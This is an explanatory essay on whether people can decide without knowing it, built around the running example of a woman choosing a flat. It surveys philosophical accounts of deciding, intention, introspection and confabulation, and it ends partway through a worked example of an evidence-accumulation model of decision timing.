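# Deciding Without Knowing It: Awareness of One's Own Choices and Reasons

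## Deciding, knowing that one has decided, and knowing why

People generally assume that they know what they have decided and can say why. Philosophers ask what this knowledge is and whether it differs in kind from what an attentive outsider could know. Psychologists ask how often people are right. Both questions depend on distinctions that everyday speech tends to blur, since words like "decide" and "reason" each have several meanings.

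Suppose Nora has been looking for a flat to rent for two months. On Thursday she viewed one beside a canal. Since then she has cancelled two other viewings, stopped opening the letting agents' emails and measured her sofa. When her sister asks on Sunday how the search is going, Nora sincerely says that she is still undecided.

She may be right. Two months of viewings are tiring, and people stop looking for flats for many reasons. But her behaviour also fits the possibility that she settled the matter on Thursday without noticing, though some philosophers deny that this can happen.

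### Leaning, deciding, intending, acting

A leaning is a preference that still competes with others. Nora can like the canal flat best and keep looking in case something better turns up. In *Free Will and Science* (2011), the philosopher Mele gives the example of someone who wants to meet friends for lunch at noon and also wants to go to a class then. Neither want is a decision. The person settles the conflict by deciding, and may well still want the thing she gave up.

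A *decision* is the event in which a person settles what to do and so forms an intention. Mele describes it as a momentary mental action, an "executive assent to a first-person plan of action". The deliberation beforehand is separate. Nora's two months of comparing rents and bus routes has led to a decision, or will lead to one, but is not itself a decision. On Mele's account, the intention arises in the act of deciding, so there is no gap between the two.

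Philosophers disagree about whether deciding is something a person does or something that happens in her, and calling a decision an event doesn't settle the question. In *Deciding as Intentional Action*, Shepherd (2014) sets out a difficulty for the view that it is something she does. Before she decides, Nora intends only to decide which flat to take, and that intention is too open to guide her towards a particular flat. Some philosophers have therefore treated decisions as passive events in which a person acquires an intention at the end of her deliberation. Shepherd defends the view that decisions are actions, and locates the person's control in her skill at deliberating and in the way she directs her attention.

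An *intention* is the state that a decision leaves behind, and it can last for months. It is more than a person's strongest desire. Bratman's (1987) planning theory treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which shape further reasoning. If Nora intends to take the canal flat, she stops considering which flat to take and turns to new questions, such as when to give notice and whether the sofa will go up the stairs. She need not have done anything yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a person can apparently intend to write a book review without having opened the book, although some philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. The *action* in Nora's case is signing the lease.

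Intentions can also arise without any decision. Mele's example is a man, Al, who unlocks his office door every morning. Al intends to unlock it, but he has no need to decide, because he is in no doubt about what to do. If he had heard a fight inside, he might have stopped, considered walking away, and then decided. So even if Nora now intends to take the canal flat, it does not follow that she ever decided to, because she could have drifted into the intention.

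*Commitment* is the point after which further evidence no longer changes the choice unless the person reopens the question. Suppose that an agent writes to Nora about a similar flat at a lower rent. If she is only leaning towards the canal, this news could change her choice. If she is already committed, it will make no difference unless something leads her to start the search again, such as the landlord doubling the deposit. Nora could be committed and still believe that she is weighing things up.

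### Deciding what to do and deciding what is true

"Decide" can also mean coming to believe that something is the case, as when a juror decides that the witness is lying. In *Free Will V*, a set of lecture notes, Holton (2009) describes the usual philosophical picture, in which a person deliberates, forms a belief by deciding *that* one option is best, forms an intention by deciding *to* take it, and then acts. Holton doubts that the stages always come in this order, and argues that people often choose first and only afterwards judge that what they chose was best.

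When Nora tells her sister that she is undecided, she may mean that she has not worked out which flat is best. That may be true even if she has decided to take the one by the canal.

A person can form a view of her own future by predicting what she will do or by deciding what to do, but even a confident prediction is not a decision. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) separates the question *whether I will* from the question *whether to*. Anyone can ask whether Nora will take the canal flat and answer by looking at evidence, such as her cancelled viewings or her known fondness for water. Only Nora can ask whether to take it, and she answers by weighing the reasons for and against, such as the rent, the damp and the morning light.

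Hieronymi gives the example of a person whose best friend is sure that she will adopt a child. The person trusts her friend's judgement and admits that she knows she will do it. But she has not decided, because she does not yet see the reasons in the way her friend expects her to. To the possible objection that nobody can be certain of her own choice and still have it to make, Hieronymi replies that a future can be certain and still depend on a person's decision, provided that the decision itself is certain. If this is right, Nora's saying "I know I'll end up taking it" does not prove that she has made up her mind.

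### Four things she may not know

Suppose from now on that Nora did decide, on Thursday evening, to take the canal flat. *Awareness of deciding* is her knowing, at the time or soon after, that she has decided. This is one of four pieces of knowledge, and she can lack any one of them while largely having the others.

Nora may not know *that* she has decided. Strictly speaking, nobody can know when they decided without knowing that they decided, but Nora could know all the particulars of the event without recognizing it as a decision. She remembers that something shifted on Thursday as she stood in the kitchen, that it concerned this flat, and that the light had a lot to do with it, but she mistakes the shift for a strong leaning.

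Nora may not know *when* she decided. In this version, she correctly tells her sister on Sunday that she has decided on the canal flat because of the light, but adds that she made up her mind that morning over breakfast. In fact she had stopped weighing the alternatives on Thursday, and at breakfast she only put the result into words. In other cases, she could not give a precise time however well she knew herself. Holton describes a back-and-forth in which an option appeals to someone, she imagines acting on it, her judgement shifts, and the shift strengthens or weakens the original choice. If Nora decided this way, it may be vague exactly when she chose, and a vague answer from her would be accurate.

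It is easy to construct a case in which someone does not know *what* she has decided, though this sounds stranger. Nora knows that she made a decision on Thursday and that she made it in order to live near her sister. She believes she decided to take a particular flat. On Monday another tenant gets it. Nora immediately writes to the agent about a flat two doors along, without feeling that she has changed her mind or needs to think the matter through again. This suggests that she had really decided to live in that street. She was right about when and why she made the decision, but she described it too narrowly.

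Finally, Nora may know that she decided on Thursday to take the canal flat, but be wrong or ignorant about why. This is probably the most familiar of the four failures and the easiest to confuse with the first. Mele warns against confusing them, because a person can be fully aware of making a decision and unaware of what caused it. Nora's inability to explain her choice is therefore not evidence that she was unaware of making it.

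### The reasons that moved her

"Why did you choose it?" can ask what counts in favour of the flat or what led Nora to pick it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour and may also be the minister's own reason for introducing it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The reduction in obesity would still count in favour of the tax, but it would not be her reason for introducing it.

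Here, a *justifying reason* is a consideration that favours a choice, and an *operative reason* is one that in fact moved the person to make it. Philosophers usually call these normative and motivating reasons. The same consideration can be both, but a person may have several good reasons and act on only one of them. Nora knows that the canal flat is bright and that it is ten minutes from her office, and she would cite either fact to defend choosing it. Yet only the light may have moved her, and she might have taken the flat even if it had been an hour away. An accurate list of the flat's merits does not show which of them moved her.

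A full explanation of a choice can include influences that were not among the person's reasons. Perhaps Nora saw the canal flat straight after three damp basements, and would have turned it down if she had seen it first. She did not treat the order of the viewings as a point in the flat's favour, and she would be surprised to hear that it mattered. A person can therefore fail to know why she chose either because she is wrong about which consideration moved her or because she misses an influence that never figured in her thinking.

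### Two ways of finding out

Suppose that on Monday Nora says, "Actually, I think I've decided." How might she have come to know this?

One possibility is *introspective access*, a way of learning about one's own mental states without observing one's behaviour or applying general theories. Philosophers disagree about how it works and what counts as introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimum conditions. The process must yield judgements about the mind, not the outside world; it must concern only one's own mind; and it must concern what is happening now or happened a moment ago. By the last condition, Nora cannot introspect on Monday what happened in her mind on Thursday. At best she can introspect her present intention and rely on memory for the rest.

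The other possibility is *self-interpretation*, in which she infers her own state of mind from her behaviour, the context and her general beliefs, as she would infer another person's. In the encyclopedia's example, someone concludes that she must like Thai food because she keeps driving across town to get it. Nora might notice the cancelled viewings and the measured sofa, and reach the same conclusion her sister did on Sunday. Some of the evidence can also be internal. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people can introspect inner speech and mental images, but know their own beliefs and desires only in the way they know other people's. On a view like this, Nora might catch herself thinking "my kitchen" and take it as evidence that she has decided.

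Nora may also use one method to know that she has decided and the other to know why. Many philosophers who believe that people have some special access to what they currently want or intend do not extend that access to the causes of their choices. On this view, Nora could know directly that she intends to take the flat but have to work out why, much as her sister would.

A correct report does not show which method produced it. If Nora did decide, and her behaviour makes this plain, introspection and self-interpretation will both lead her to say "I've decided", perhaps with the same confidence. She may not be able to tell which method she used, since quick, practised interpretation can feel like simply knowing. Separating the two requires a case where they lead to different answers because the outward signs are missing or misleading. This is one reason to be cautious about taking people at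 their word, even when they are right. *Introspection* (Sackur, 2026) describes how cognitive scientists treat people's reports about their own minds as data that a theory must explain, without assuming that the reports are true.

Self-interpretation is not necessarily less reliable than introspection. Someone who knows her own habits well may interpret herself very accurately, and introspection is not guaranteed to be right.

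### Confabulation

A person *confabulates* when she sincerely explains her choice but her explanation does not draw on what actually produced it. In an older, clinical use, the word refers to a symptom of some memory disorders. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes a man with brain damage who has been married for thirty years but says he has been married for four months. When asked how he could already have four children, he answers that they are adopted. He is filling a gap in his memory with something that seems plausible to him, without trying to deceive anyone.

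Sincerity separates confabulation from lying. Nora, for example, took the flat only to annoy her former partner, who lives opposite, but tells her sister that she took it for the light. She is lying if she knows her real reason, and confabulating if she believes what she says.

Some definitions of confabulation also require the explanation to be false. Bortolotti prefers to define it by its lack of grounding, because a person without access to the relevant evidence can still say something true by accident. Nora might reason that everybody likes a bright flat, conclude that the light must have attracted her, and happen to be right. She would still be confabulating by the definition used here. She would not be if she had based her explanation on noticing that for two months she crossed every dark flat off her list. That would also be self-interpretation, but it would rest on behaviour that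 her liking for light had caused.

People can give a mistaken answer to a "why" question in several ways, and not all of them are confabulation. Bortolotti's distinctions between these ways can be applied to the choice of a flat. Suppose Nora says that she chose the canal flat because it was the brightest, when it was no brighter than the others. She may have believed that it was the brightest and chosen it for that reason, in which case she is wrong about the flat but right about her reason. Or the order of the viewings may have swayed her, and she thought of brightness only when her sister asked, which is confabulation. Or she may have heard the question as a request to defend her choice and offered a common justification for choosing a flat, without meaning to say what had moved her. Her defence is then a poor one, but she has not misreported her actual reason, because she has not reported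 it. A listener who hears only "it was the brightest" cannot tell which of these happened.

The same questions arise for language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, because they can choose between options and give explanations for their choices. An explanation can be fluent and plausible whether or not it draws on the computation that led to the choice.

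## Can there be a decision of which the person who made it is unaware?

In Nora's story, she settles on the canal flat on Thursday and still sincerely calls herself undecided on Sunday. Some philosophers would say this is impossible because anyone who makes a decision knows they have made it, so either Nora knew or she had not decided. Others think a decision can go unnoticed. Peter Carruthers goes further and argues that nobody is ever conscious of deciding.

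### Closing a question

People can be certain of their future actions without evidence. In an example from Ogleznev (2011), *Intentionality in Herbert Harts legal philosophy*, a man says "I think I will do it, but I am not sure", and later "I know now what I will do". He may have learned nothing about himself in between and simply made up his mind. Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, argued that this kind of certainty is necessarily connected with deciding.

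Philosophers often describe deciding as settling a question, a usage that Vierkant (2015), in *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?*, traces to Elizabeth Anscombe. Together, the two ideas suggest an argument:

1. To decide whether to do something is to close the question whether to do it.
2. A person who does not know that a question is closed goes on deliberating about it.
3. A person who is still deliberating about a question has not closed it.
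4. Therefore, a person who has decided knows that she has.

The conclusion follows, and premise 1 is fairly safe. Premise 3 is plausible if "deliberating" means weighing considerations that could still change the outcome. Lying awake comparing rents need not be deliberating in this sense, since people also go over considerations that can no longer change the outcome.

But this makes premise 2 hard to believe. Deliberation ends when a person stops being open to the considerations, whether or not she believes she has stopped. People often stop doing things without noticing. Someone can stop being angry with her brother and find out only when he calls. Nora stopped opening the letting agents' emails, and if asked why, she might have said she was tired. The argument therefore supports only a disposition to stop deliberating, not awareness.

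A defender could reply that Nora will find out as soon as her sister asks. If she tries to weigh the flats again, either she really weighs them, and the question is still open, or she finds that she cannot reopen it and learns that she has decided. The philosopher Sarah Paul accepts that people sometimes discover in this way that they are already settled on something. But they can discover this only if the matter was settled before they knew it. And Nora may not try to weigh the flats again when her sister asks, but just repeat what she last remembers thinking.

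The certainty that Hampshire and Hart describe is also about what one will do, not about one's own mind. Clark argues in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. If so, Nora believed by Sunday that she would take the canal flat, but she could have failed to notice this belief or taken it for a forecast. In other cases the certainty is missing. Vierkant describes a gambling addict who knows that she may well gamble tonight, yet decides after deliberation that she will not. She has made a decision, but she would be unwise to feel certain that she will keep to it.

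Anscombe's work suggests a different route to the same conclusion. She thought that people know their intentional actions without observing themselves: a cook does not have to watch her hands to learn that she is chopping onions. As Kirley, in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, explains, on her view nobody can act intentionally without this practical kind of knowledge. Applied to deciding, her thesis gives this argument:

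1. A person who does something intentionally knows, without observation, that she is doing it.
2. Deciding is something that people do intentionally.
3. Therefore, a person who decides knows that she is deciding.

Philosophers who regard decisions as passive events will reject premise 2. Shepherd cites Galen Strawson, who thinks that most decisions are a kind of rational reflex, though they feel like actions to some people. If Strawson is right, a person may fail to notice her decision, just as she may fail to notice the moment she falls asleep.

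Premise 1 faces a well-known counterexample from Donald Davidson, which Shepherd and Carter (2022) quote. A man presses hard on his pen, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. He has no confidence that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is doing it intentionally. According to a recent defence that Kirley describes, Anscombe's thesis concerns what a person is in the course of doing, so such cases do not count against it.

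The copier's position is close to that of Nora, who meant to choose a flat and may have done so without knowing it. Even if the defence works, it gives her only the knowledge that she is in the process of choosing. She already knew that, but she didn't know that she had finished.

### Unnoticed intentions

The psychologist Daniel Wegner defined an intention as a conscious idea of one's own action that comes immediately before the action. A review of Mele's book *Effective Intentions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out Mele's objections. A driver who sees that she is about to hit a car has such an idea, but does not intend to hit it. And people can hold an intention for months, then act on it without its coming to mind at that moment. What makes a state an intention, on the kind of view Mele favours, is the work it does:

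1. A state is an intention because it holds a plan in place and, at the right time, starts and guides the action.
2. A state can do this without the person's being aware of it.
3. Therefore, a person can have an intention of which she is unaware.

In support of premise 2, Mele points to experienced drivers, who flip the indicator before a turn and may not be conscious of intending to. A driver signals only at junctions where she means to turn, which counts against the objection that signalling is mere habit with no intention behind it. The reviewer found it unclear how far the book committed Mele to unconscious intentions, but Mele says plainly in *Free Will and Science* that he accepts them, at least for actions done straight away.

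To make an unconscious decision, a person must be in doubt about what to do, actively settle the matter and fail to notice having done so. The driver who signals out of habit is in no doubt about what to do. Like the man unlocking his office door, she has an intention that she never decided on, so her case does not yet show that there are unconscious decisions.

Mele's account allows for a person who decides without being aware of it. He explains *conscious* deciding separately, as deciding while being aware, throughout the brief act, that one is doing it. The word "conscious" would add nothing if every decision involved awareness. But the fact that his account allows unaware decisions is not evidence that they happen.

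One proposal, inspired by Richard Moran's work, is that a person finds out what she intends by considering what she has most reason to do. Paul replies that a person's reasons often don't show what she intends. A shopper faces a row of identical soup cans and takes one. A drinker judges that he ought to stay at home but intends to go out anyway. On Paul's account, both know what they intend through deciding what to do.

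On her view, consciously deciding to do something normally produces an intention, so a person who decides is entitled to ascribe that intention to herself and can infer from it what she will do. This knowledge rests on grounds, unlike the certainty in Hampshire and Hart's account. It can still be special to the person, because some grounds are normally available only to her, a point made about accounts of this kind in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015).

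A person can decide to do something without intending to do it. In Paul's example, Anna thinks through the damage that her affair is doing and decides to end it, but she is so attached to her lover that she will never try. Paul thinks that Anna wrongly believes she intends to end the affair, and that she intends to continue it without knowing this. The intention she is unaware of is not a routine one. Paul admits that such examples are hard to make conclusive, since one can usually say that the person did form the intention and later changed her mind.

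On Paul's stricter view, someone who doesn't know whether she has decided generally has not. To decide is to undertake something in thought, as when one thinks "It's settled, I'll do it" and means it. Paul compares deciding to promising. Just as a promise does not exist until someone makes it, no hidden decision exists before the conscious act that expresses it. She does not rule out unconscious events that resemble decisions, but she would probably say that Nora acquired an intention on Thursday without deciding in the ordinary sense.

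Part of this disagreement is about the word "decision". Suppose Nora was in doubt, the light in the kitchen ended her doubt, and afterwards a cheaper flat would not have changed her mind. If the only reason for refusing to call this a decision is that she did not notice it, then "every decision is conscious" is true by definition and implies nothing about what happened to Nora. A better reason is that if her doubt ended without her noticing, she might not have *done* anything to settle the question. But if Shepherd is right that people control their decisions through deliberative skill and attention, Nora may have had that control, since she was attending to the light and comparing flats with some skill. Neither obviously required her to realize that she was reaching a conclusion.

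### Carruthers's case against conscious decisions

Carruthers's view of decisions comes from his general theory of self-knowledge. On this theory, people are directly aware only of sensory items such as inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings, and they work out their other mental states with the same faculty they use to work out other people's. Decisions are not sensory, and Carruthers tells Ayan in the interview *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought* that people learn of their decisions only by interpreting sensory items.

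People interpret their own minds quickly and without noticing, so the result feels like direct knowledge. Carruthers calls this "the illusion of immediacy" and suggests that it is a by-product of a useful shortcut. When somebody says "I want to help you", a listener already has to judge whether the speaker is sincere. Conversation would be unmanageable if the listener also had to judge whether the speaker had read his own mind correctly, so people assume that everyone, including themselves, knows their own mind directly.

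Shepherd, in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding* (2013), reconstructs two arguments from Carruthers's work. One applies the theory directly:

1. A mental event is conscious only if the person has introspective access to it.
2. People have no introspective access to the forming of beliefs, intentions and similar attitudes.
3. To decide is to form an intention.
4. Therefore, no decision is conscious.

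Carruthers still thinks that people generally know their own minds. Nora could have interpreted herself correctly within a second of deciding, and she would then have been aware of deciding in the sense used here, which requires only that she know, however she came to know. But on his theory this knowledge depends on a further step of interpretation, which can come late or go wrong. His view therefore allows for decisions that people are unaware of making, without implying that they are common.

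Some theorists of consciousness deny premise 1. They count a state as conscious if it is available to guide thought and action, whether or not the person can introspect it. But most of the dispute is over premise 2. Carruthers appeals to people's readiness to confabulate. He also argues that if people read their own minds by a special method, some disorders should damage that method but leave the reading of other minds intact, or the reverse. He finds no such disorders, and says that autism and schizophrenia affect both abilities.

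Shepherd objects that evidence of confabulation mostly concerns the reasons for a choice. He imagines a father, Dan, who has one ice-cream sandwich and two children. Dan tells himself that he will give it to the more deserving child, pictures his daughter's delight and gives it to her. He does not see that he favours her, and later he may explain at length how much she deserved it. That explanation would be a confabulation, but he could still have been fully aware of deciding to give her the sandwich.

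Carruthers cites two experiments on the choice itself. In one, from 1992, Brasil-Neto and colleagues asked volunteers to choose which index finger to move when they heard a click. The click came from a magnetic stimulator, which the researchers aimed at the brain in one condition. When they stimulated motor areas, 80 per cent of the volunteers who moved within 200 milliseconds used the finger on the opposite side of the body, which those areas control. The volunteers were unaware of any influence. Carruthers concludes that the pulse caused the movements and that the volunteers mistakenly reported deciding on them.

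Shepherd thinks this overstates the result. The pulse made no difference to volunteers who responded more slowly, and among the faster ones it only changed how often they chose each finger. It may have tipped people who were already close to choosing that finger. He supports this with a 2012 experiment by Selen and colleagues, in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting while the researchers nudged their arms. Their reflexes to the nudges grew stronger as they came closer to a judgement, so the motor system seems to be involved before a decision is complete. Brasil-Neto and colleagues also did not record how their volunteers described their choices, which makes it hard to call the descriptions false.

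In the other experiment, Wegner and Thalia Wheatley found that people sometimes claimed to have intended to stop a cursor that someone else had stopped. Shepherd notes that participants were unsure even about unforced stops, rating their own intention at about 56 out of 100. These findings suggest that reports of deciding can be wrong, but they do not establish that every such report is an interpretation.

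Carruthers also needs an answer to a more general objection. Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic, unconscious thinking from slow, effortful, conscious thinking. One could grant him everything he says about the fast kind and maintain that the slow kind ends in conscious decisions. Carruthers (2007), in *The illusion of conscious will*, responds with a claim about the causal role that anything must play to count as a will. The resulting argument runs roughly as follows:

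1. A decision leads to action without any further reasoning about what to do.
2. The only conscious events that could be decisions are sensory ones, such as saying "I'll do it" in inner speech.
3. Inner speech leads to action only after further, unconscious reasoning about what to do.
4. Therefore, no conscious event is a decision.

Shepherd illustrates the argument with a worker, Agent Z, who is wondering whether to leave early. She goes over the reasons for staying, says to herself "I'm leaving" and stands up. According to Carruthers, the words did not settle whether she would leave, though it is natural to think that she decided as she said them. Unconscious processes first had to interpret the words and produce the belief that she had decided to leave. That belief then combined with a standing desire to do whatever she had decided, and only then was she set to go.

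Inner speech can fail to settle a question. Vierkant mentions the person who tells herself "get up now" and then turns over for another five minutes. But Carruthers has to show that inner speech *always* fails to settle the question.

Shepherd argues that the extra belief and desire are redundant. An intention already includes a readiness to act, so once Z has one she does not also need a desire to do what she has decided. A belief that one has decided normally comes after the decision, so it would be odd for that belief to help produce it. Carruthers adapted this account from Keith Frankish, who had proposed it for intentions about the future, where a person must stick to a plan despite later temptations. Z does not face that problem, because she is leaving now.

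Vierkant thinks Carruthers could give up these details and still make his case, as long as some unconscious practical reasoning follows the inner words every time. Nobody has shown that it does, and experiments alone might not settle the matter, because we would still need to define which unconscious processes count as reasoning about what to do. Carruthers is right only if some of what happens in Z's nervous system between "I'm leaving" and her first step towards the door could still have led her to stay. If all of it merely carries out the choice, she decided when she spoke.

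A person's own experience may not settle the question either. Mele once took part in an experiment like Benjamin Libet's, in which people flex a wrist whenever they like and report when they first felt the urge. When no urges came, he began silently saying "now!" and flexing each time. He regarded these as conscious decisions, but he concedes that, on one interpretation of such experiments, he was acting on a standing intention to flex whenever he said "now!". In that case, the word was a starting signal and he had made the decision earlier.

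Shepherd also offers a fallback in case Carruthers is right that unconscious processes form our intentions. Suppose you consider a plan to get off the couch in five seconds, say "sounds good" to yourself and begin to count. Suppose also that this conscious assent makes it 90% likely that unconscious processes will form the intention to get up. Shepherd suggests that assent this reliable might deserve to be called a conscious decision, even though the intention forms a moment later. He admits that this changes the concept, since for Mele deciding is forming the intention. On the revised concept, a person could decide to get up without ever forming the intention, which in this example would happen one time in ten.

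A bolder reply is that the conscious undertaking is enough to settle the question. Paul's comparison with promising suggests this, as does Hieronymi's claim, which Vierkant discusses, that settling a question is not an extra psychological event. On this view, to intend to leave is to have answered yes to the question whether to leave. If Z has sincerely answered yes, then on one reading of the claim she has settled the question, whatever her nervous system does next.

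The difficulty arises when she tells herself to get up but stays in her chair. A promise binds a person even if she does nothing about it, but people use the idea of an intention partly to explain what moves someone to act. Vierkant points out that if a sincere inner yes were enough for an intention, nobody could ever be wrong about having one, and intentions might never move anyone. He therefore separates two senses of "settling a question". A person can consciously understand herself as having settled it, and she can actually be set to act. The two usually go together, but the person who stays in her chair has settled the question only in the first sense.

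Nora's case is the reverse. On Thursday she became set to take the flat without thinking she had settled anything. Described this way, her case involves no contradiction, and it doesn't require Carruthers to be right about everyone else.

### A brain without a deciding stage

All of these positions assume that deciding is an event, and that a person may or may not be aware of it. The cognitive neuroscientist Thomas James, in *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (2025), challenges the assumption. Many of his colleagues picture the brain as first sensing, then deciding, then acting. James argues that it has pathways for sensing and for acting, which constantly influence each other, but no separate stage for deciding in between. The more radical part of his argument concerns causes:

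1. Only physical events can cause actions.
2. A decision is not a physical event. It stands to the activity of the nervous system as a description stands to the thing it describes.
3. Therefore, decisions do not cause actions.

He compares a decision to an object's centre of gravity. Moving the object's parts changes its centre of gravity, but nobody can move the parts by shifting the centre of gravity. In the same way, neural activity produces the action and also makes it true that the person has decided. Because the decision and the action go together, the decision seems to cause the action.

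James uses an example from robotics to support the claim that a deciding stage is unnecessary. Engineers gave a robot a few simple reflexes, such as turning towards a target and backing away after a collision. In ordinary surroundings it wandered about. When the engineers placed the targets in alcoves along the walls, it began to follow the walls as if it had adopted a strategy, although nobody had built in a rule for doing so. James does not deny that people make decisions. In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, he says that the word "decision" is useful for describing behaviour, but that it is a mistake to infer a matching process in the brain.

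The weak point is premise 2. Someone who believes that everything is physical can say that a decision *is* a pattern of neural activity, and so can cause actions like any other physical event. Mele reasons this way about intentions. He says that for a neuroscientist, proof that the physical correlates of an intention helped to cause an action would be proof that the intention did. James also describes decisions both as effects of neural activity and as descriptions of it, but a description of something is not normally one of its effects.

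James's claim about stages does not depend on the claim about causes, and it is more plausible. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) investigates the proposal that choosing an action and carrying it out are two modes of a single system. If so, the brain has no compartment for deciding, but it can still switch from one mode to the other, and a person might or might not notice the switch. James also limits his argument to fairly simple choices, such as ordering from a menu. He sets aside choices that involve long reasoning, which would probably include choosing a flat after two months of looking.

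Within those limits, whether a person can be unaware of her own decision depends on which of James's definitions one adopts. In the article, he reserves "decision" for something that a person experiences and "choice" for an observable selection. A diner reading a menu makes dozens of eye movements, each of which selects one place to look rather than another. She is unaware of nearly all of these choices, but she cannot be unaware of a decision, because James defines a decision as something she experiences.

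In the university's account, "decision" is a term for describing behaviour. If so, Nora had decided as soon as her behaviour fitted the description, and she could easily have been the last to describe herself that way. But there may have been no particular moment when she decided, just as there was none when the robot adopted its strategy.

### What each position predicts

The dispute is about how far to trust people when they say whether they have decided, so a test needs some other sign of commitment. One possibility is to offer new evidence, such as a listing for a cheaper flat, and see whether it could still change their choice.

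If people always know when they have decided, those who sincerely say they are undecided should still be open to evidence about their options. Finding people who believe they are still choosing but are no longer moved by such evidence would count heavily against this view. Its defenders could reply that these people had not really decided, but they would need a reason other than the lack of awareness.

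Mele could accept that such people exist without changing his account, which makes his position safer but less informative. His examples suggest looking to routine action, where people have little doubt about what to do, for intentions they are unaware of.

Paul's account suggests that remembering a decision helps people stick to it. She imagines finding that she intends to build a squirrel house but no longer knows why. She may well keep the intention if she remembers deciding to build it, but otherwise it will start to seem alien to her and she will reopen the question. People who drifted into a plan without remembering a decision should therefore give it up more readily than people who remember choosing it, even when the reasons for it are equally good.

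If Carruthers is right, a person's reports of deciding should depend on the cues available to her for interpreting herself. Changing her inner speech, or what she notices about her own behaviour, should change her report even when the underlying decision stays the same. Her mistakes about her own decisions should also resemble her mistakes about other people. A patient who could no longer recognise her own mental states but could still recognise other people's normally would be strong evidence against him.

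If Shepherd's reply is right, people can be badly wrong about why they chose something and still be right that they chose it. His fallback also requires that conscious assent be a good predictor of what people then do.

James's view implies that researchers will not find a brain process devoted only to deciding. The activity they find should also serve sensing or movement, and in tasks that let people move and explore freely, it should be hard to say where deciding ends and acting begins.

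## How a decision is completed and how its completion is noticed

If Nora has committed herself to the canal flat, a listing for a cheaper one should make no difference to her. Researchers can run a faster version of this test in the laboratory, presenting the evidence within about a second and working out which parts of it affected the choice. One experiment on people and another on rats have used this method to study decisions that have no outward sign, and both rely on the same model of how a decision ends.

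### Adding up evidence

A viewer watches dots flickering on a screen and has to say whether they are moving left or right overall. Most of the dots jump about at random, but a few drift to the right. She can learn little from a single glimpse, because random jumps can look like leftward motion, so she does better by combining many glimpses.

*Evidence accumulation* is a model of how she does this. In this model, the brain keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each moment of viewing adds a small amount if the motion looked rightward and subtracts a small amount if it looked leftward. These samples are noisy, so the total fluctuates, but it tends to rise if the dots are drifting right. When the total reaches an upper threshold, the viewer commits to "right", and when it reaches a lower one, she commits to "left". The adding then stops, so even if the dots keep moving for another half a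 second, they no longer affect her choice.

A higher threshold makes her slower but more accurate, because chance runs of misleading samples are less likely to push the total that far.

Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017), in *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, give two formulas for the simplest version of the model. The first is the probability that the viewer chooses "right":

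P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2κB(C − C₀)))

The second is the average time at which she reports having decided, counted from when the dots appear:

T = [B / (κ(C − C₀))] × tanh(κB(C − C₀)) + d

The symbols have the following meanings:

- C is the strength of the motion, meaning the proportion of dots that move together. It is positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward motion.
- B is the distance from zero to either threshold.
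- κ (kappa) is the viewer's sensitivity, or how strongly a given amount of motion pushes the total in one direction.
- C₀ is her bias, the motion strength at which she is equally likely to choose either side.
- d is a fixed delay, which covers everything except the adding itself, such as the time the image takes to reach the relevant parts of the brain.
- e is the constant 2.718..., and tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1 as its input grows.

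When C equals C₀, the evidence favours neither side and the adding takes B² seconds on average. As the motion gets stronger, this time shrinks towards zero.

B, κ and C₀ appear in both formulas, so we can work them out from how a viewer's decision times change with the strength of the motion, then use them to predict how often she will choose "right". The delay d appears only in the second formula, so the prediction about her choices stays the same even if she reports every decision a fifth of a second late.

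### Setting a clock to the moment of decision

Kang and colleagues used this link to test whether people can tell when they have made a decision. Many researchers had thought that nobody could check people's reports of this, because a silent decision leaves nothing to compare the reports with.

Five people watched moving dots that surrounded a small clock, whose single hand went round once every 2.7 seconds. The dots stayed on the screen for between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, and for the full 0.8 seconds in three-quarters of the trials. The clock kept running after they vanished. After a further delay, the participants heard a beep and moved a stylus to a target on the left or right. Finally, they turned the clock hand back to where it had been when they decided which way the dots were moving. They could also press a button if they had not decided or did not remember where the hand had been.

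The clock came from Libet's experiments on spontaneous movements, in which he compared people's reported intentions with the readiness potential, a slow rise in brain activity before a movement. Kang and colleagues added the delay before the answer. Someone who moves as soon as she decides may report when her hand moved instead of when she decided. Their participants kept still until the beep, so they had no movement of their own to time.

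The participants trained over several days. They practised with the clock by reporting when they had heard a tone, until at least 80 per cent of their answers were within 0.2 seconds of the true time. Each then completed between 870 and 2,030 trials of the main task.

Four of the five participants reliably reported deciding earlier when the motion was stronger. The researchers fitted the time formula to each person's average clock settings and put the resulting B, κ and C₀ into the choice formula. They used the choices to select which trials to average, but not to estimate the three values. They selected trials this way because the simple model only describes the timing of choices that agree with the evidence.

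For the first participant, the clock settings gave a threshold B of 0.62, a sensitivity κ of 40.4, a bias C₀ of 0.007 and a delay d of 0.131 seconds. Suppose that 3.2 per cent of the dots are moving right. C − C₀ is then 0.032 − 0.007 = 0.025. Multiplying 2 × 40.4 × 0.62 × 0.025 gives about 1.25, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.25)) is about 0.78. This person should therefore choose "right" in 78 per cent of such trials. The time formula gives 0.34 seconds for the adding and, with the delay, an average clock report of 0.47 seconds. The same calculation for other motion strengths gives these predictions:

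| Dots moving right | Time spent adding | Clock report | "Right" choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38 s | 0.51 s | 41% |
| 3.2% | 0.34 s | 0.47 s | 78% |
| 6.4% | 0.24 s | 0.37 s | 95% |
| 51.2% | 0.03 s | 0.16 s | almost 100% |

With no net motion, the prediction is 41 per cent and not 50 because this participant had a slight bias towards "left".

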